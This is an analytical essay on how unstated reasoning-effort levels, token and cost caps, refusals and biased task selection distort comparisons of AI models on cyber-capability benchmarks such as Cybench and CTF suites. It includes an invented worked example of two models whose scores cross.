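The simplest rule is to run both models at the same effort label, which suits a developer who will change only the model name in a script. But the same label can mean different amounts of thinking, even for models from one company. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), the launch post for a coding model, reports that the new model used 30% fewer thinking tokens than GPT-5.1-Codex when both ran at medium, and still scored higher on SWE-bench Verified. Matching by label understated the improvement because the newer model was also thinking less. If a newer model thinks more at the same label, the rule exaggerates its skill.

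A tester can also leave the effort unset for both models. This shows what customers get if they never change the settings, which matters to a manager buying a tool for a large team. But vendors choose defaults partly for speed and price. GPT-5.1's default effort was "none", so a test of defaults would have compared it without reasoning to rivals that were using reasoning.

Researchers who want to know which model makes better use of its thinking can compare scores at the same number of tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a version of this approach to track progress over time, capping every model at 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, especially recent ones, which gain most from larger budgets. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also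 solved the sixth on every attempt. A shared cap doesn't fully equalise token use, since one model may stop far short of it.

The choice of token count can decide the winner. In its study of inference scaling, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate, and that the ability to use a large budget seemed to depend on the model. Suppose two models follow the lines *a*₁ + *b*₁ log₂ *T* and *a*₂ + *b*₂ log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens per attempt. If their slopes differ, the lines cross where

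log₂ *T* = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) / (*b*₂ − *b*₁).

Two models' scores can cross as the token budget grows, with one model leading at smaller budgets and the other at larger ones. If they cross within the range people use, you can't tell which model is better by testing them at a single budget.

Comparing models at equal cost shows a buyer which one solves more for the same money. *Beyond Success Rate*, the cost-aware study of security agents, made this comparison by replaying finished runs and counting a challenge as failed once its spending passed a lower cap. On Cybench, GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 35.9 points under a cap of $0.80 per attempt and by 19.7 points under the full $2.10. The lead shrank because GPT-5.5 had solved most of its challenges cheaply, while Opus needed the higher cap.

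Under the cost rule, a price cut could reverse a ranking even if the models stay the same. For models on a routing service, the study had to average the prices of three providers.

The last rule compares models at their best settings. An agency judging how dangerous a model could be would want this, because a determined attacker can try every level. The rule doesn't account for the cost of the best setting and, like OpenAI's "maximum at any effort", it favours lucky runs, especially for a model with many levels to try.

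### Two invented models whose curves cross

In this made-up example, two models, A and B, attempt the same 100 CTF challenges at four effort levels. Model A does well with little thinking and gains 4 points each time its tokens double. Model B starts lower but gains 12 points per doubling. It uses twice as many tokens as A at each effort level and costs twice as much per token. To keep the arithmetic simple, cost includes only output tokens.

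| Level | A: tokens per challenge | A: cost | A: solve rate | B: tokens per challenge | B: cost | B: solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20,000 | $0.20 | 52% | 40,000 | $0.80 | 42% |
| Medium | 40,000 | $0.40 | 56% | 80,000 | $1.60 | 54% |
| High | 80,000 | $0.80 | 60% | 160,000 | $3.20 | 66% |
| Max | 160,000 | $1.60 | 64% | 320,000 | $6.40 | 78% |

Model A's default is medium and model B's is high. Each of the five rules picks out a different pair of cells.

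| Matching rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label, medium | 56% | 54% | A by 2 |
| Same label, high | 60% | 66% | B by 6 |
| Both at their defaults | 56% (medium) | 66% (high) | B by 10 |
| Same tokens, 80,000 | 60% (high) | 54% (medium) | A by 6 |
| Same tokens, 160,000 | 64% (max) | 66% (high) | B by 2 |
| Same cost, $1.60 | 64% (max) | 54% (medium) | A by 10 |
| Each at its best | 64% (max) | 78% (max) | B by 14 |

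By the formula above, the token curves cross at about 135,000 tokens per challenge. The same data show that a security firm with $1.60 to spend on each challenge should choose A and that a government concerned about the worst case should worry more about B. A leaderboard that printed only "A 56%, B 66%" would wrongly lead the firm to choose B. A footnote naming the two effort levels wouldn't help, because the firm would still need B's score at medium and A's at max.

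### Whether unstated effort undermines rankings

The argument against rankings that leave out the effort level has three premises:

1. Effort changes cyber scores.
2. The models in the ranking used different amounts of effort.
3. Readers don't know how large that difference was or which model it favoured.

When two models are tested at unequal effort, readers can't credit the whole gap between their scores to the models themselves, but the ranking can still be correct. The observed gap is *G* = *M* + *E*, where *M* is the gap that would remain if the tester matched the models' effort by some chosen rule, and *E* is the part due to unequal effort. If *E* can't exceed some bound in either direction, any *G* beyond that bound has the same sign as *M*, so the models are ranked in the right order even though *G* may differ from *M* in size.

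This partly supports the objection that gaps between models are often larger than effort effects. Excluding two scores below 10% caused by refusals, the Cybench results in *Beyond Success Rate* ranged from 25.6% for the small GLM 4.7 Flash to 94.1% for GPT-5.5. No effort effect measured on a cyber task comes close to that 68-point gap, so this argument doesn't cast doubt on the order of those two models. But GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek v4 Flash, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra each scored between 85.5% and 87.2% in one of its runs. Almost any difference in effort, or chance alone, could reorder them.

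Setting the bound takes judgement. The largest clear effect on a cyber task is GPT-5's 14-point difference on CyberGym, but on the non-cyber Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna gained more than 30 points between reasoning off and xhigh. Readers should distrust much larger gaps when one model may have run with reasoning off than when the settings may have differed only between medium and high.

Combining many benchmarks only partly corrects for differences in effort settings. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) merged about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, about seven months ahead of the trend, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5. The scores came from developers' system cards, leaderboards and published charts. Averaging them should cancel out random differences in effort, but it wouldn't remove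 the bias if one developer always tested at its maximum setting and another at its default.

Epoch AI also found that some of the benchmarks people first used to compare the two models were nearly saturated, which made a real difference in exploit-writing hard to see. Scores can therefore be close even when the models differ greatly in skill, and a small gap can also reflect a difference in effort.

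The second premise is often true, and sometimes the developer says so. In its Codex-Max launch post, OpenAI compared the new model at xhigh with GPT-5.1-Codex at high. Codex-Max scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 79.9% on SWE-Lancer, compared with 73.7% and 66.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex. OpenAI introduced xhigh with Codex-Max, so each model ran at its top level. The comparison is fair under the last of the five rules but unfair under the first. Readers can judge it for themselves because the table includes the effort levels.

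Defenders of maximum effort in safety tests have a good answer to the second premise. If the question is whether a model could help an attacker do serious damage, it is right to run every model at its maximum and to treat differences in token use as part of the result. OpenAI adopted this policy for capability tests in August 2026. The policy is still a reason to publish the setting, since readers can't otherwise tell a maximum-effort score from a default one. It also suits questions about one model at a time, because a comparison between models can depend on the attacker's budget. In the invented example, B is more dangerous if the attacker has plenty of money, but A is more dangerous if the attacker has $1.60 per target.

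Unlabelled scores can also be defended if a missing label means that the tester used the default setting, since the score would then reflect ordinary use and readers could look up the level. This weakens the third premise only where testers did use the default, and a missing label may not show that. OpenAI left the level out of its GPT-5 CTF results while running other tests in the same card at high. Defaults can also differ for the same model, as they have between Claude Code and the Anthropic API. Published scores don't always reflect ordinary use either, since OpenAI published its Codex-Max scores at xhigh while recommending medium "as the daily driver for most tasks".

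The third premise is the easiest to remove, because a tester can run the missing setting. *Beyond Success Rate* gives an example from BOTS v1, in which an agent investigates simulated break-ins by searching a company's security logs. Claude Opus 4.8, whose default is high, scored 93.9%, and GPT-5.5 with no stated level scored 81.0%. When the study also ran GPT-5.5 at high effort, it scored 81.4%. Opus still led by 12.5 points, so the difference in labels explains almost none of the gap. A difference in the amount of thinking could still matter, since the two vendors' high levels may not be equal.

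The argument's conclusion is too strong. Unstated effort makes the size of every gap uncertain, but it makes the models' order uncertain only when a plausible effort effect could be as large as the gap. The conclusion is also incomplete, because *M* itself depends on the matching rule, as the invented example shows. Even complete labels therefore give readers only the gap between two models under particular test conditions, since no single gap holds under all conditions.

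### From 27% to 76% in three months

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) warned that the company's coming models might reach its High threshold for cyber risk. As evidence of fast progress, it cited CTF scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) repeated both scores the same day in a story about accelerating capabilities.

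The post gives no test conditions. They appear in the GPT-5 card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which present their CTF scores only in charts. The table lists the information given in the text of the two cards.

| Condition | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Effort level in the CTF test | not stated | not stated |
| Highest effort level available | high | xhigh |
| Effort level stated for other tests | high (SWE-Lancer, PaperBench) | xhigh (PaperBench) |
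| Context windows | not stated | up to 10, with compaction |
| Verbosity | highest the model was trained on | not stated |
| Difficulty tiers | high school, collegiate, professional | professional only |
| Attempts and score | 16 attempts, pass@12 | 16 attempts, pass@12 |
| Tools | Linux machine with security tools | the same |

The number of attempts, the scoring and the tools therefore match. The challenges probably match too, because Epoch AI treats OpenAI's CTF results from GPT-5 onwards as a single series, on a set that OpenAI had revised before GPT-5 came out. The post doesn't name a difficulty tier, but both figures are probably for the professional tier, the only one in the later card.

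The largest known change is in how long the model could work. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a long hacking attempt fills it with command output. Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model trained to compact its history and continue in a new window. In the card, OpenAI names this ability to handle long tasks as a main cause of the higher cyber scores. Compaction depends partly on the model's training and partly on the harness, which has to support it.

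Effort is a possible second change. If OpenAI ran each model at its top level, GPT-5 ran at high and Codex-Max at xhigh, but neither CTF section confirms this. How much could the extra level have added? The answer depends on how pass@12 behaves at low scores, where it magnifies small differences. If every challenge were equally hard and a model solved each with probability *p* per attempt, then

pass@12 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹².

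A pass@12 score of 27% then corresponds to a 2.6% chance of success per attempt, and 76% corresponds to 11.2%. Doubling the per-attempt chance from 2.6% to 5.2% would raise pass@12 from 27% to about 47%. GPT-5's success rate on CyberGym nearly tripled between minimal and high effort, but a step from high to xhigh would probably do much less. Real challenges also vary in difficulty, which reduces how much a per-attempt gain raises pass@12. Still, a modest gain per attempt from extra thinking could account for a noticeable part of the 49-point gap.

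Evidence from outside OpenAI's own harness is mixed. Irregular, which had tested GPT-5 in August under its former name, Pattern Labs, compared the two models for the Codex-Max card and found that Codex-Max had similar or slightly weaker offensive skills. Codex-Max solved nine of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one. OpenAI notes that Irregular's test didn't make full use of compaction and that fuller use could have raised the scores. That fits the view that much of the 49-point gain depends on working across several context windows, and it means a user whose harness lacks compaction shouldn't expect a gain that large.

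The 27% may also understate what GPT-5 could do in August. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, put GPT-5 into their company's penetration-testing agent. The agent's pass rate on internal benchmarks rose to 79%, from 55% with its previous combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. XBOW sells this agent, the benchmark tasks differ from OpenAI's, and the post doesn't compare GPT-5 inside and outside the agent on the same tasks. The result still suggests that OpenAI's harness left some of GPT-5's ability unused.

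Other results support a real improvement between August and November. The Codex-Max card gives results for every model on four attack simulations. GPT-5 failed all four, GPT-5-Codex passed two and Codex-Max passed all four. GPT-5-Codex came out before OpenAI trained any model to use compaction, so its two passes can't come from that training. The card doesn't give effort levels for these tests either.

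OpenAI's two scores reasonably describe what its strongest set-up could do on these challenges in each month. The 49-point difference is probably larger than the model's improvement would be with everything else held fixed, and the cards don't contain enough information for a better estimate.

### Labels, refusals and cost in one study

*Beyond Success Rate* controls its conditions better than most published comparisons. Every model ran in the same kind of harness on the same 39 Cybench challenges, with three runs each, and most had a cap of $2.10 per run. But the study lists differences in reasoning settings across models among its limitations. The GPT-5.6 models and Claude Fable 5 ran at high effort, while the entries for GPT-5.5, the DeepSeek models and Opus 4.8 have no effort label. The study notes that Opus 4.8 defaults to high.

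Refusals distort the ranking far more than reasoning effort could. The study scores a refused run as a failure. The table's last column, calculated from the study's counts, excludes refused runs.

| Model | Effort label | Solve rate | Runs refused | Solve rate without refused runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | 100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | none | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | 86.4% |
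| GPT-5.6 Luna | high | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | high | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | high | 0% | 117 of 117 | – |

Sol's low score at high effort came from refusals, since it solved all 11 of the runs it didn't refuse. The score therefore doesn't show that high effort makes Sol less capable. The last column isn't a fair ranking either, because models don't refuse at random, and the runs they accept may be easier. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol's solve rate rose to 87.2%, which is a better estimate of its skill than either 9.4% or 100%.

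Sol's first Cybench score shows what a customer without verification got in early July 2026, and its second shows what a verified customer got two weeks later. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1%, seven points higher than the verified Sol, but it ran in May with a different effort setting and account status, so the gap doesn't show that the older model is better at CTFs.

BOTS v1 scores moved in the opposite direction in the verified runs. Sol fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, Terra from 92.1% to 77.9% and Luna from 83.7% to 71.2%. The models, effort label and harness were the same, and the runs were ten days apart. The study doesn't attribute the drop to verification, because OpenAI may have changed something else on its servers between the runs. Whatever the cause, an uncontrolled variable moved all three scores by 12 to 14 points, more than most effort settings have moved cyber scores.

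GPT-5.5's two BOTS v1 scores, by contrast, barely differ between effort settings. At high effort, the model made 7% more tool calls and cost 14% more, but gained only 38 points out of 10,300. A moderate effect is still possible, because the exercise has only 31 scored questions and the 95% interval for each score is more than 25 percentage points wide. The model may also have remembered some answers, which could have reduced the effect. It earned 54.9% of the points when given only the questions, with no logs or tools.

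On BOTS v1, doubling the cost cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score by less than a point. This result may not carry over to offensive tasks. On Cybench, the same model gained about ten points when its cap rose from $0.80 to $2.10. The study's explanation is that a larger budget on CTFs gives an agent more chances to recover from a false start, while on BOTS v1 the agent often spends the extra money on more searches after missing the important clue.

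### Challenges chosen for one model's failures

A comparison between two models can be unfair even at matched settings if the tasks were selected using one model's results. For example, OpenAI chose 63 CTF challenges because GPT-5.3 Codex had low solve rates on them "with high compute", which biases any comparison on that set against GPT-5.3 Codex.

Suppose a developer tests an old model and a new model on 200 challenges, and each solves 137. The new model solves 40 of the 63 that the old one fails, and fails 40 that the old one solves. If the developer keeps only the 63 challenges that the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one 63%, although they were equal on the full set. This filter removes every challenge that only the old model solved.

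Real filters are less strict than this, since a low solve rate isn't always zero. If the developer also reuses the selection runs as the old model's score, bad luck in those runs will make the score too low, as with a reused pilot run. Running the old model again removes this smaller bias but not the first one.

The bias probably extends to related models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 may share some of GPT-5.3 Codex's weaknesses, and a set built from those weaknesses would be harder for them than for an equally skilled model from another company.

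Choosing tasks at a single setting also distorts the effort curve. The high-compute runs removed challenges that GPT-5.3 Codex could solve with extra computation, so its curve on the remaining challenges would look flatter than on the original set. Filtering at low effort would create the opposite bias, because it would keep challenges that the model could solve with more thinking. OpenAI doesn't specify whether "high compute" means a high effort level, long runs or many attempts.

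This bias casts little doubt on GPT-5.6 Sol's score of about 97%, since a model that solves nearly all the challenges a strong predecessor failed to solve is very good at such challenges. However, it affects the measured gap between the two models. An unfiltered set, or one filtered with several unrelated models, would measure that gap more fairly.
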